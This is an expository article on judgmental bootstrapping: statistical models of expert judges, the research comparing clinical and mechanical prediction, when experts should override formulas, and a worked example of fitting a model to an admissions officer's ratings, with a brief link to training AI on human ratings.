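# Judgmental Bootstrapping: Statistical Models of Expert Judges and Their Use in Training AI

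## Judges, formulas and models of judges

Judgmental bootstrapping is a method of improving on a person's judgment by using a statistical model of that judgment. An analyst collects the person's decisions on a set of cases, fits an equation that predicts those decisions from the information the person had, and then uses the equation in the person's place. Psychologists and management scientists developed the method in the 1960s and early 1970s, and in most of their experiments the equation predicted events somewhat better than the person it was based on. The subject now matters to AI developers too, because they train many of their systems on human ratings, which are inconsistent.

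Suppose a college admissions officer reads an application in March and gives it 7 out of 10. In June she reads the same unchanged application without recognising it and gives it 5.

Researchers call the officer a *judge*, their term for anyone whose decisions or predictions they study. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) lists an admissions officer alongside a pathologist, a stockbroker and a psychologist who takes calls at a suicide prevention centre. All four work from *cues*, pieces of information about a case that someone can code as numbers. The officer's cues include an aptitude-test score and ratings by high-school teachers. The *criterion* is the outcome or verdict that a researcher scores the judgment against. For the officer, it might be the applicant's grades at the end of the first year.

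The gap between the 7 and the 5 is *noise*, which is variation in a person's judgments of the same case. Goldberg attributed it to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, and wrote that the clinician "has his days". *Bias* is error that recurs in the same direction. If the officer gives an extra point to every applicant from a well-known school, and those applicants later do no better than the rest of their files would suggest, her March and June ratings both contain that error. Averaging the two ratings reduces the noise but does not remove the extra point.

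Two correlations summarise how well a judge does. A correlation runs from −1 to 1; it is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when neither gives any linear indication of the other. *Reliability* is how closely a person's repeated judgments of the same cases agree. Rorer's *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures* gives the example of a judge whose decisions on the same cases on two occasions correlate at .60. *Validity* is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion. An officer who ranked applicants by the alphabetical order of their surnames would have perfect reliability and a validity near zero. Unreliability limits validity, because the noise in an officer's ratings is unrelated to how the students turn out. Goldberg wrote that such error "can serve no other purpose than to attenuate his accuracy".

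Validity does not measure uniform bias. If an officer marks every applicant two points too low, the officer's validity stays the same, because a correlation depends only on whether the higher ratings go to the better students. The bias still matters a good deal if the college admits everyone above a fixed score.

### Two contests between a person and an equation

Suppose two analysts each take the same 300 files of past students from the college's archive. The first gets the students' first-year grades from the registrar and fits an equation that predicts the grades from the cues, without using the officer's ratings. This equation is an *actuarial formula*. The second doesn't use the grades. She fits an equation that predicts the officer's own 300 ratings from the cues. Her equation is a *model of the judge*, and using it in the officer's place is judgmental bootstrapping. As Armstrong (2001)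 points out in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, the two equations look much alike. Both are typically weighted sums of cues, and they differ in whether they predict actual outcomes or the expert's forecasts.

Either equation's predictions can now be compared with the officer's on new files. The comparison between a judge and an actuarial formula is older and more famous. Grove and Meehl describe it as one between a formal method (an equation, a graph, a table) and an impressionistic conclusion that someone reaches "in the head", and the formal method has nearly always done at least as well. Comparing a judge with a model of the judge tests whether the officer would do better if she followed her own policy consistently.

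An actuarial formula may beat an admissions officer because it draws on the registrar's records, which contain facts about students that she never learned. An analyst derives every weight in a model of the officer from her ratings, so the model can beat her only by leaving out errors in those ratings. The two kinds of equation are easy to confuse because the same psychologists worked on both, often with the same data, and both usually outperform an expert. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a linear model "proper" if an analyst chose its weights to fit the criterion as well as possible. A model of a judge is "improper" because its weights fit the judge.

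The two equations also suit different situations. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguished cases where "output values" are known from cases where they are unknown. He advised organisations with a reasonable sample of recorded outcomes to fit the formula to them and ignore the human judges. Goldberg agreed, and thought the expert should then work as a scientist, looking for new cues and better ways to combine them. Armstrong likewise recommends modelling the judge only where outcome data are missing or poor.

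Analysts often lack the outcome data they would need to fit a formula. Goldberg's psychologist at the suicide prevention centre only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. He has opinions, based on some experience, about which callers are in danger, but no table of outcomes. Dawes describes a graduate department that would like to admit students who will achieve what he calls "professional self-actualization". Nobody has a good definition of it, and even with one the department could not measure it until at least 20 years after the students had finished their doctorates. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ice-cream franchise with shops in New England that is about to open its first shop in a distant country, where it has no sales records. In each case an analyst can still ask an expert for judgments and fit a model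 to those.

An analyst can build a model of a judge without any recorded outcomes, but needs outcomes to find out whether the model is more accurate than the judge. Goldberg tested the method on psychiatric patients whose diagnoses were already on record. He argued that if models beat judges where researchers can check, it is reasonable to assume that they also do so where researchers cannot. The argument is sensible, and every practical use of the method depends on it, but it is an extrapolation. Settings without outcome records may differ from those with them, partly because people who never learn how their decisions turned out have had less chance to correct a mistaken policy.

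### Where the idea and the name came from

The earliest known example comes from American corn shows in the early twentieth century, where experts ranked ears by their looks. One of them, a Professor Holden, defined the best ear as the one that will bring the greatest profit when planted, though judges saw only the ear itself. His definition appears in *Judging Corn*, a 1910 article reprinted in part in *Contributions of Corn Yield Tests*. According to Armstrong, a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears in a 1917 study and fitted a model of a typical expert, which showed that the experts overrated one cue. Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, drew on Hughes's work in a 1923 article about what goes on in a corn judge's mind. He concluded that jobs that consist of thinking could be studied systematically in order to improve them, as Frederick Taylor had done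 with manual jobs.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the comparison between judges and actuarial formulas its modern form in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed the roughly 20 studies then available. Grove, in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits him with putting the question at the centre of applied psychology. Meehl studied formulas fitted to outcomes, while models of judges came from other lines of work, including military computing. *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense* (Yntema and Torgerson, 1961), written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory with support from the US Army, Navy and Air Force, considered systems that must act in real time. It proposed that a person should tell the computer how he wants decisions made and then let the machine make them. It also mentioned in passing the "intriguing possibility" that judgments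 computed in advance from a person's rules might sometimes be better than those he would make case by case. Dawes regarded this as the first statement of the idea.

Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, developed another version for scheduling production and employment in factories. The usual approach was to derive a decision rule from a model of the company's costs. Bowman instead took the rule's coefficients from the managers' own past decisions, and tried this on half a dozen test cases. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, summarizes the underlying theory that a manager's decisions are good on average but vary a great deal around that average. In the terms used above, Bowman assumed that managers have much noise and little bias. The case for replacing a manager with his own average rule depends on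 that assumption, and Kunreuther set out criteria that a company's situation must meet before anyone relies on it.

By 1966 the psychologists Dudycha and Naylor had concluded that once researchers have a person's strategy, the human "should be removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy". Goldberg quotes them with approval, and he admits at the start of his 1970 paper that its ideas are "hardly novel". But unlike earlier researchers, he both set out mathematically when a model will be more valid than its judge and tested the result on 29 clinical psychologists, most of whom were less accurate than their models. Goldberg cited Bowman as well as Yntema and Torgerson in 1970, so Armstrong cannot be quite right that the researchers of the 1960s did not know of one another's work until Dawes reviewed it in 1971.

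Dawes built a model of the decisions made by a graduate admissions committee he sat on at the University of Oregon. He called the procedure *bootstrapping*, after the image of people lifting themselves by their own bootstraps, because it uses a judge's own decisions to produce better ones without outside help. His first explanation of why this should work, which he later doubted, is still the easiest to grasp. A committee member may give sensible weight to aptitude, past performance and motivation, yet be swayed on a given day by a headache or by whether the last few applications were strong. The model leaves out such influences because they are not among its cues.

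Armstrong calls the name unfortunate, and it has caused confusion. Statisticians use "the bootstrap" for a technique that Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, eight years after Dawes's paper. An analyst draws many new samples at random, with replacement, from a single data set and sees how much an estimate varies between them. In machine learning the word has at least two other meanings. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, it means updating one estimate of future reward using another estimate. It can also mean training a model on labels that the model itself has produced. Judgmental bootstrapping differs from all of these because it replaces a person with a model of that person. The full name "judgmental bootstrapping" avoids the ambiguity, and some researchers prefer "policy capturing".

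### Fast judgments and considered ones

The officer's two ratings differed although she had the same file and, presumably, about the same time to assess it. People's judgments also change when they have more time, information or reflection. A *fast judgment* is one made quickly, with little information or reflection. A *considered judgment* is the one the same person reaches after adequate time, information and reflection. Someone comparing two chatbot answers may pick one within half a minute, but the other after an hour spent checking the claims in both.

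Developers of AI systems would often like to train on considered judgments, but these can take an hour per comparison, while fast judgments take half a minute, so most of the judgments they can collect in quantity are fast. Can a model trained on a person's fast judgments come closer to that person's considered judgments than the fast judgments themselves do? This question has the same form as Goldberg's about the psychologist and his callers, with fast judgments in place of the judge's decisions and considered judgments in place of the criterion.

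Using a person's slower verdicts as the criterion has a precedent in Goldberg's own experiment. The criterion there was a psychiatric diagnosis, which Dawes describes as based on more extensive information than the test scores that the 29 psychologists saw, although other people made the diagnosis. Whether a model of the quick verdicts can come closer to the slow ones depends on why the two differ. If the difference is mostly noise, the model may remove it, but if haste biases people in a consistent direction, for instance towards whichever answer sounds more confident, a model that fits the quick verdicts well will reproduce that bias.

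## Formulas fitted to outcomes, and experts who override them

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace comparisons of experts and formulas to a study that the Illinois parole board published in 1928. A sociologist named Burgess examined 21 facts about each of 3,000 paroled prisoners, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences. His formula counted the facts that experts considered favourable or unfavourable, giving each the same weight. Three prison psychiatrists, who had access to all 21 facts, made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the formula at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided, while the formula gave a prediction for every prisoner.

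Burgess fitted nothing to the parole outcomes, so this count is not, strictly speaking, an actuarial formula. Researchers group it with fitted equations, actuarial tables and computer programs as "mechanical" prediction, which covers any procedure that always gives the same answer for the same facts. They call judgments people make in their heads "clinical", whether or not those people are clinicians.

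A 1943 study by Sarbin is closer to the admissions officer's work. College counsellors predicted the first-year grades of new students, and so did an equation with two cues, an aptitude-test score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both cues, plus an interviewer's notes, several more tests, a personality inventory, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies, siblings and the magazines in the student's home. They then interviewed each student themselves. The two methods were about equally accurate for women, but for men the equation accounted for 8% more of the variation in grades.

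Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia had a larger gap. She scored patients on 30 items and compared the resulting prognosis with the one that the psychiatric staff reached at a conference before treatment. The scale was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatrists were right for 52% and 49%. Over all 343 patients, the scale was right for roughly 81% and the psychiatrists for roughly 45%. Many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' own impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The staff could evidently supply useful information, but they did much worse when they had to combine it.

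In all but one of the roughly 20 comparisons in Meehl's 1954 book, the formula did at least as well as the experts. Meehl counted the remaining study as a win for the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated, and Grove and Meehl think he should have counted it as a tie.

### How often the formula wins, and by how much

Grove, Zald and colleagues later carried out a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). They looked for all studies in English since the 1920s that compared human with mechanical predictions of health or human behaviour, and found 136 usable ones containing 617 comparisons. The experts included psychologists, social workers, parole boards and medical specialists. Their predictions included recovery from cancer, college grades, business failures, survival in air-crew training and the results of football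 games.

Grove's team included only studies in which both methods predicted the same cases, and left out comparisons in which the experts could decline to judge the hard ones. The two methods also had to use the same information, or one had to use a subset of the other's. The formula never had more information than the expert, and in most of the studies it had less. Grove and Meehl observe that the extra information might explain an expert's win in these studies, but not a loss.

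Grove and colleagues counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference was big enough to matter in practice, for example a hit rate of 60% against 50%, or a validity of .57 against .50. The formula was favoured in 64 studies and the expert in 8, and 64 were ties. The average advantage of the formulas was about 10%. Grove and colleagues also report that formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. The well-known tally of 64 out of 136 is 47%, the top of that range.

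Formulas beat experts in only about half of the studies or fewer, but they rarely lose. When the two tie, Grove and Meehl would choose the formula because it generally costs less. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost the taxpayer at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply an equation. Grove and Meehl also give an example in which the formula cost more. An automated interpretation of one personality test then cost about $30, and a clinician paid $30 an hour could interpret the same test in 10 to 40 minutes.

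Grove and Meehl had hoped that the 8 exceptions would reveal a field in which experts do better, but they found no common feature, and the exceptions did not cluster in any subject or profession. The most likely explanation seemed to be chance combined with the experts' extra information. They admit that someone who favours expert judgment could read the same numbers as evidence that experts do better in a small minority of settings.

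*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is a later meta-analysis of 25 samples from 17 studies, covering only hiring and admissions. The experts knew the jobs and organisations concerned, and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The average validities were as follows.

| What was at stake | Formula | Expert |
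|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The difference for job performance is large. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a moderately selective employer who lets experts combine the data in their heads could lose a quarter of the correct hiring decisions that the same data would support. But an equation looks more accurate than it is when tested on the same people used to fit it, because its weights partly fit chance patterns in that sample. Kuncel and colleagues therefore estimated how well each equation would do on a fresh sample. Under their strictest correction, the formula lost its advantage for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform it on either.

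Results also vary widely around the averages. In one sample, the University of Oregon admissions committee that Dawes studied had a validity of .19, against .40 for an equation. In a 1964 study of 38 students by Robertson and Hall, faculty ratings had a validity of .74, against .54 for the formula. With so few students, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Doctors do much better in a more recent review than psychologists or personnel managers do here. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, found 41 studies that compared clinicians with prognostic models, which predict how a patient's illness will turn out. Most of the studies measured discrimination, meaning how well the predictions separate patients who will have the outcome from those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability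 that a patient who had the outcome received a higher risk estimate than a patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of .50. The median AUC was .73 for the models and .71 for the clinicians. Of 124 comparisons, 31 favoured the model, 35 favoured the clinician and 58 showed no significant difference.

This is hard to reconcile with 64 wins to 8. The way of counting explains some of the disagreement. A small study may find no significant difference even when the real difference is large, and many of the 124 comparisons came from the same studies. Doctors may also notice things at the bedside that nobody entered into the model. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues judged 39 of the 41 studies to be at high risk of bias, so the evidence is also weak. Still, it would be rash to assume that a published medical model will rank patients better than the doctor treating them.

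The models were better calibrated than the doctors in the four studies that compared calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients she gives a 20% risk have the outcome, and likewise for other risks. Discrimination, like validity, is unaffected by uniform bias, so a doctor can rank patients well and still overestimate everyone's risk.

Hit rates can also mislead when the question is whether a patient has a disease. A doctor who orders treatment on slight suspicion misses few cases but raises many false alarms, while a rule with a stricter cut-off misses more cases and raises fewer false alarms, even if both rank the patients identically. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors largely to such thresholds. Which is preferable then depends on how much worse it is to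 miss the disease than to treat a healthy person.

### What the experts' defenders say

Grove and Meehl reply to 17 objections that psychologists had raised to these comparisons since Meehl's book. One is that the experts in the studies were not good enough, but in the meta-analysis neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how experts fared against the formula. If only one or two of 100 clinicians across 20 studies beat the formula, a clinician who expects to do the same needs a track record to show he can.

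Practice with feedback doesn't reliably make experts as accurate as formulas, either. In a 1965 experiment, Goldberg told judges the correct diagnosis immediately after each judgment for 861 trials, and they were still much less accurate than an equation that gave four test scores equal weight. Other studies of feedback have had conflicting results. When feedback helps, it seems mainly to bring weaker judges up to the level of better ones. Grove and Meehl add that anything an expert learns from mistakes can also be built into the equation, which will then apply it every time.

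Another objection is that researchers deprive experts of information they normally use. Grove and Meehl can reply that the experts usually had more information than the formula, but this does not fully answer the objection. A psychologist who sees only a patient's test scores has as much information as an equation based on those scores, but much less than she would have after an hour with the patient. Sarbin's study is better evidence because his counsellors had the students' files and had also talked with the students.

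Practitioners also object that the task is artificial, since they seldom make bare predictions in their work and instead try to understand patients or change what happens to them. Grove and Meehl answer that choosing a treatment involves a prediction, because the practitioner expects the treatment to make a good outcome more likely. If a deeper understanding of the patient is useful in practice, it should make such predictions more accurate. This answer seems right but incomplete, because predicting who will recover is different from predicting who will recover because of the treatment, and a formula that is accurate for the first may be inaccurate for the second.

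A formula fitted elsewhere may be less accurate in a clinic whose patients are different. Grove and Meehl consider a formula that was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several places. If it loses 10% in a new clinic, it is still ahead, unless the clinicians there are much better than their colleagues elsewhere. Clinicians also move between clinics, and the weight they give each piece of information comes from the patients they saw during training. A clinic that is worried about the formula can have a trainee record its hits and misses for a couple of years.

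Grove and Meehl have less patience with the argument that statistics concern groups, whereas a clinician deals with a unique person. They imagine a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds and is told that percentages are irrelevant because nobody is exactly like him, an answer no sensible patient would accept. They do see a real difficulty in choosing the group. An actuary could estimate Meehl's chance of dying within the year from the death rate of white men aged 75. The estimate rises when she learns that he has a damaged heart valve, falls when she learns that he walks five miles a day, and rises again when she learns that he has an enlarged ventricle. Each added fact makes the group more like Meehl but also smaller, until it contains too few people to give a stable rate. She then has to stop adding facts, and one she left out may be decisive.

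### The broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of such a fact in 1954. A sociologist has an equation that gives Professor X a .84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X has broken his thigh bone and is immobile in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick to .84. The equation has no cue for broken legs because they are too rare. Each kind of rare event may be unimportant on its own, but there are many kinds, and together they could affect a sizeable number of cases.

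Everyone accepts that the sociologist should override the equation here, but experts commonly argue that they should be free to override a formula whenever they see something special in a case. Grove and Meehl object by considering predictions with two possible answers, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. The expert and the formula have the same hit rate on the cases where they agree, and exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. So if experts were right in more than half of the disagreements, they would have the higher hit rate overall. The comparative studies show that experts hardly ever have the higher hit rate. Grove and Meehl think experts fail to notice this because they remember the cases in which they would have corrected the formula's mistake and forget the others.

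The conclusion that experts' overrides tend to be wrong is a little too strong for the data. If an expert and a formula have equal hit rates, the expert must have been right in exactly half of their disagreements. Nearly half of the 136 studies were approximate ties, so in those studies the experts' disagreements with the formula probably did little net harm or good.

The argument also treats alike disagreements that arise for different reasons, as Grove and Meehl go on to say. An expert may depart from the formula because she knows of a special fact, like a broken leg, or merely because she weights the ordinary cues poorly or inconsistently. In an invented example, an expert and a formula each predict 100 cases. They agree on 80, and both are right in 60 of those. In 5 of the 20 disagreements, the expert has spotted a special fact, and she is right in 4. In the other 15, she has only weighted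 the usual cues differently, and she is right in 5.

| Who decides | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The expert, as she normally works | 69 |
| The formula | 71 |
| The expert, forbidden to use special facts | 66 |
| The formula, except where the expert has a special fact | 74 |

The expert's special facts are excellent, but she still loses to the formula because the harm from her other disagreements with it outweighs the benefit of those facts. Forbidding her to act on special facts makes her worse. She does best when she follows the formula and overrides it only for a special fact like a broken leg. Grove and Meehl suggest teaching clinicians to do this, with a high threshold for overriding, if research ever shows that their special facts are good. They knew of no studies on that question.

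A high threshold for overriding a formula is sensible because an expert's reasons can be much weaker than a hip cast. Anyone can see the cast, and nobody doubts that a man in one will stay at home. A parole board, by contrast, might reject a favourable prediction because the prisoner seemed evasive at his hearing. The board may be wrong about the evasiveness, and the link between seeming evasive and reoffending is far less certain than the link between wearing a cast and missing a film.

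### Adjusting a forecast and averaging with it

Grove and Meehl's calculation counts any disagreement with the formula as an override, even if the expert never saw the formula's answer. Economic forecasters, by contrast, run a statistical model of the economy and then often adjust its output by hand. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the records of four prominent forecasters who adjust their models with those of three models run without adjustment, and found that the adjusted forecasts were more accurate overall. As a more direct test, it also compared adjusted forecasts with the unadjusted output of the same models. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, though with some significant exceptions.

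Economists may be unusually well placed to adjust a model's forecasts. A forecaster may know about a strike or a new tax that the model has no cue for, and such events are closer to the broken-leg case than a parole board's impressions are. She also starts from the model's figure and decides how far to move it, instead of combining all the cues again in her head.

An expert's forecast can also be averaged with a model's, which avoids having to choose between them. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) tested this in five business forecasting situations. In all five, combining the manager's forecast with a simple statistical model predicted better than either did alone. The combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, by an average of .09 over the better of the two. This was a 16% improvement, which implies that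 the better source alone had an R² of about .56. Blattberg and Hoch checked the result on data they had not used for fitting, and also examined weighting the two forecasts equally.

Adding a less accurate forecast can help because the two sources make partly different errors, and when one is too high and the other too low, the average lies between them. Suppose that neither source is systematically too high or too low, that the worse one's typical error is s times the better one's, and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. The error variance of the average is then (1 + s² + 2ρs)/4 times that of the better source. The average is more accurate than the better source whenever that fraction is below 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, the manager's typical error can be up to 1.7 times the model's before averaging stops helping. With a correlation of .5, the limit falls to 1.3.

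This result bears on an objection that Grove and Meehl dismiss quickly, that nobody has to choose between the two methods because sensible people use both. They reply that if an applicant to dental school scores well on the equation but the dean's committee opposes him, the school cannot both admit him and turn him away. The school can, however, average the equation's score with the committee's rating and admit the applicants with the highest averages. Grove and Meehl have no reason to object to this, because the average is itself a mechanical rule with the committee's rating as one of its cues, and they say elsewhere in the article that a formula may include a skilled clinician's rating. Their evidence counts against letting the committee make the final decision.

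### Finding the cases where an expert helps

A fixed average gives the expert the same weight in every case, even when she knows nothing special about it. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a way to find the cases in which her opinion is useful. For example, if two patients have identical X-rays and a doctor can tell which of them is ill, she must know something that is not in the X-ray. Exact duplicates are rare, so Alur and colleagues look for groups of cases that the available algorithms cannot distinguish.

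More exactly, they choose a class of algorithms and call a group of cases indistinguishable if no algorithm in the class makes predictions that vary with the outcome inside the group. (The covariance between prediction and outcome, a measure of how far they move together, must be no larger than some small number α.) The analyst divides all past cases into such groups and, for each group, fits a small equation that predicts the outcome from the expert's prediction alone. When a new case arrives, she finds its group and puts the expert's prediction into that group's equation. If the expert's past predictions in that group had no relation to the outcomes, the equation gives the new prediction a weight of zero.

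Alur and colleagues prove that if all predictions lie between 0 and 1, the method's mean squared error within a group is lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least 4c² − 2α, where c is the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes in that group. The factor of 4 arises because fitting a line to the expert's predictions reduces the squared error by c² divided by the variance of those predictions, and the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most one quarter.

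They applied the idea to a task in which people guessed from photographs whether groups that had just attempted an escape-room puzzle had got out. An algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time. The best set of human guessers, some of whom had seen a few solved examples, was right 67.3% of the time. Yet among photographs to which the algorithm gave similar scores, the human guesses still helped predict which groups had escaped, so people had seen something that the algorithm missed.

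Their medical experiment concerned atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Three radiologists and eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition read the same 500 chest X-rays. On average, the radiologists and the algorithms did not differ significantly in performance. All eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), so they could not distinguish which patients in that group had the condition. The radiologists could to some extent, and one of them correctly identified 84.0% of the patients in the group who had it and 42.9% of those who did not.

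Alur and colleagues score diagnoses by the correlation between yes-or-no answers and the truth, and by this measure all three radiologists beat every algorithm in this group. But a method that always gives the same answer scores zero, however often that answer is right. The percentages in the paper fit a group of 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without, so the algorithms, which diagnosed a collapse in every patient, were right in 106 of 148 cases. Two of the radiologists diagnosed 107 patients correctly and the third 97. They cleared some healthy patients but missed about as many sick ones, or more. Whether a hospital should send these X-rays to a radiologist therefore depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed collapse, much as it does with the older diagnostic rules. The comparison may also have favoured the radiologists a little, because the diagnosis treated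 as correct was the majority vote of five other radiologists.

Burgess's and Sarbin's formulas could use only facts that someone had chosen and recorded as numbers. The X-ray algorithms are neural networks that work from the image itself, and their developers trained them on 224,316 X-rays from about 65,000 patients. The radiologists in this experiment also saw only the X-ray. They had no information that the algorithms lacked, so whatever they added came from reading the same image differently, which a better algorithm could learn to do. All eight algorithms date from 2021 or earlier, so the 29.6% is weak evidence of how much a radiologist would add to a system built today.

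A doctor who has examined the patient may know things that no algorithm could extract from an X-ray. Alur and other colleagues had earlier found evidence of this in emergency-room triage, where algorithms were more accurate than physicians but lacked some information that the physicians had. Better training on the same records would not supply that information, so someone would have to record what the physicians had noticed or ask them about it.

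## Fitting a model to one person's decisions

An analyst who wants to model the admissions officer first has to find out what she looks at when she reads a file. The analyst then codes each of these cues as a number, chooses a set of files and asks the officer to rate them, including some twice to measure her reliability. A regression, the standard method for fitting a weighted sum, finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings. Finally, the analyst checks whether the equation also predicts her ratings of files that weren't used to fit it. Researchers call this procedure policy capturing or judgment analysis. They used the two names interchangeably in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022).

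### A small example

Suppose the officer rates eight files in March and the same eight in June, without recognising them. The analyst has coded three cues (an aptitude-test score, school grades and a teachers' rating) as 1 for high and 0 for low, and the eight files cover every combination.

| Test | Grades | Teachers | March rating | June rating | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
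| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 8.25 |

The equation has the form

Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃

where Y′ is the predicted rating, the X's are the cues, the b's are their weights and a is a constant. Regression chooses a and the b's so that the squared differences between the 16 actual ratings and the predicted ones add up to as little as possible. Because these files are balanced, anyone can find the weights by hand. The four files with high test scores have an average rating of 7 and the other four an average of 3.5, so the weight on the test is 3.5. The same subtraction gives 1.5 for grades and 1 for the teachers' rating. The constant is 2.25.

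One applicant has a high test score, low grades and a good teachers' rating. The officer rated this file 6 in March and 8 in June. The model's score is 2.25 + 3.5 + 1 = 6.75 both times because the cues did not change. This score differs slightly from 7, the average of her two ratings, because the model's weights also depend on how she rated the other seven files.

### Listing and coding the cues

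Armstrong advises analysts to ask the expert in an open-ended interview what information she uses, and then to ask other experts and read earlier studies, because people do not always know what influences them. A job interviewer who thinks she is judging candidates' skills may be responding to their height, looks or accent.

The effect of omitting a cue depends on whether it is correlated with the cues in the model. Suppose the officer gives credit for difficult courses, but the analyst has not coded course difficulty. If it is unrelated to the other cues, its effect on her ratings looks like noise, and the model discards this sensible part of her policy along with her random inconsistencies. If students with high test scores also tend to take difficult courses, the regression adds part of the credit for those courses to the weight on test scores. The model then predicts most of her ratings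 well but overrates students with high scores and easy courses.

Including every conceivable cue is not a solution, because each one adds another weight to estimate. Armstrong thinks that regression seldom works well with more than five cues and that even three can be too many. He would also drop any cue whose fitted weight has the opposite sign to the one the expert expects. This reduces the risk of fitting chance patterns, but it could also remove evidence of something the expert does unknowingly, which the interviews were likely to miss.

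Coding matters most when more of something is not always better. Armstrong gives the example of a department hiring new PhDs. Having no publications is a bad sign, but a very large number may suggest that the papers are poor. He suggests two yes-or-no cues, one for having published at all and one for having published more than six papers. A weighted sum can then represent a preference that rises and then falls with the number of papers.

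### Choosing the cases

Real files have the advantage that the officer is used to them, but their cues are usually correlated. Students with high test scores tend to have high grades, so her ratings contain little evidence about which of the two she responds to. The standard error of a weight, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of files to another, shows the size of the problem:

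SE = (s_Y / s_X) × √[(1 − R²_Y) / ((1 − R²_X)(m − k − 1))]

Here s_Y and s_X are the standard deviations of the ratings and of the cue, m is the number of files, and k is the number of cues. R²_Y is the share of the variation in the ratings that the equation accounts for, and R²_X is the share of the variation in this cue that the other cues account for. If the cue is unrelated to the others, R²_X is zero. If the other cues account for 75% of its variation, the standard error doubles. With three cues, an analyst who would need 50 files if the cue were unrelated to the others would then need 188 for the same precision.

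Unstable weights do less harm to predictions than one might expect. Suppose one sample of files gives weights of 3.5 for the test and 1.5 for grades, and another gives the reverse. Both equations assign the same score to a student who is high on both cues or low on both. They disagree by two points about a student with a high test score and low grades, but such students are rare if the cues are strongly correlated. The instability becomes a problem when the college starts getting applications from a different kind of student, or when someone uses the weights to explain the officer's decisions.

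Too few files cause trouble even if the cues are uncorrelated. Armstrong describes a study by Ebert and Kruse in which analysts forecast the returns of 20 securities from 22 cues. A regression with that many weights could reproduce any 20 forecasts exactly, including 20 random numbers. (Ebert and Kruse used an automatic procedure to select among the cues, which carries its own risk of fitting chance patterns.)

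A small sample can also lead an analyst to conclude that a judge ignores a cue that the judge actually uses. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) discusses a textbook example with six cues and 30 cases, in which one weight was not statistically significant. Ten more cases of the same kind would probably have made it significant. In a study of 26 psychiatrists deciding whether to prescribe a drug, the average number of symptoms that counted as used was 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0, depending on which conventional significance threshold was applied.

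Made-up cases let the analyst combine the cues freely, as in the table above, and vary something that has never varied in the records, such as the price of a product. Armstrong suggests at least 20 made-up cases or more than 100 real ones, though he calls these rough estimates. Other specialists whom Beckstead cites recommend more, at least 50 and preferably 80 or 90 for four to ten uncorrelated cues. Most judges can get through 40 to 75 cases in an hour.

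Made-up files can describe cases that nobody would meet in real life. If the officer assumes that a file with perfect test scores and failing grades contains a clerical error, her rating of it is poor evidence of her usual policy. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, tried to avoid this by having a stockbroker choose the facts used to describe each company. The broker picked 11 from standard company reports and agreed that each could take two values, such as a rising or falling trend. He also said that no combination would seem unreal. This gave 2,048 possible companies, and Slovic selected 128 in a pattern that still let him separate the effects of single facts and pairs of facts. The broker spent about 10 hours on the ratings and a colleague spent about 9, and both said that they could picture real companies as they read.

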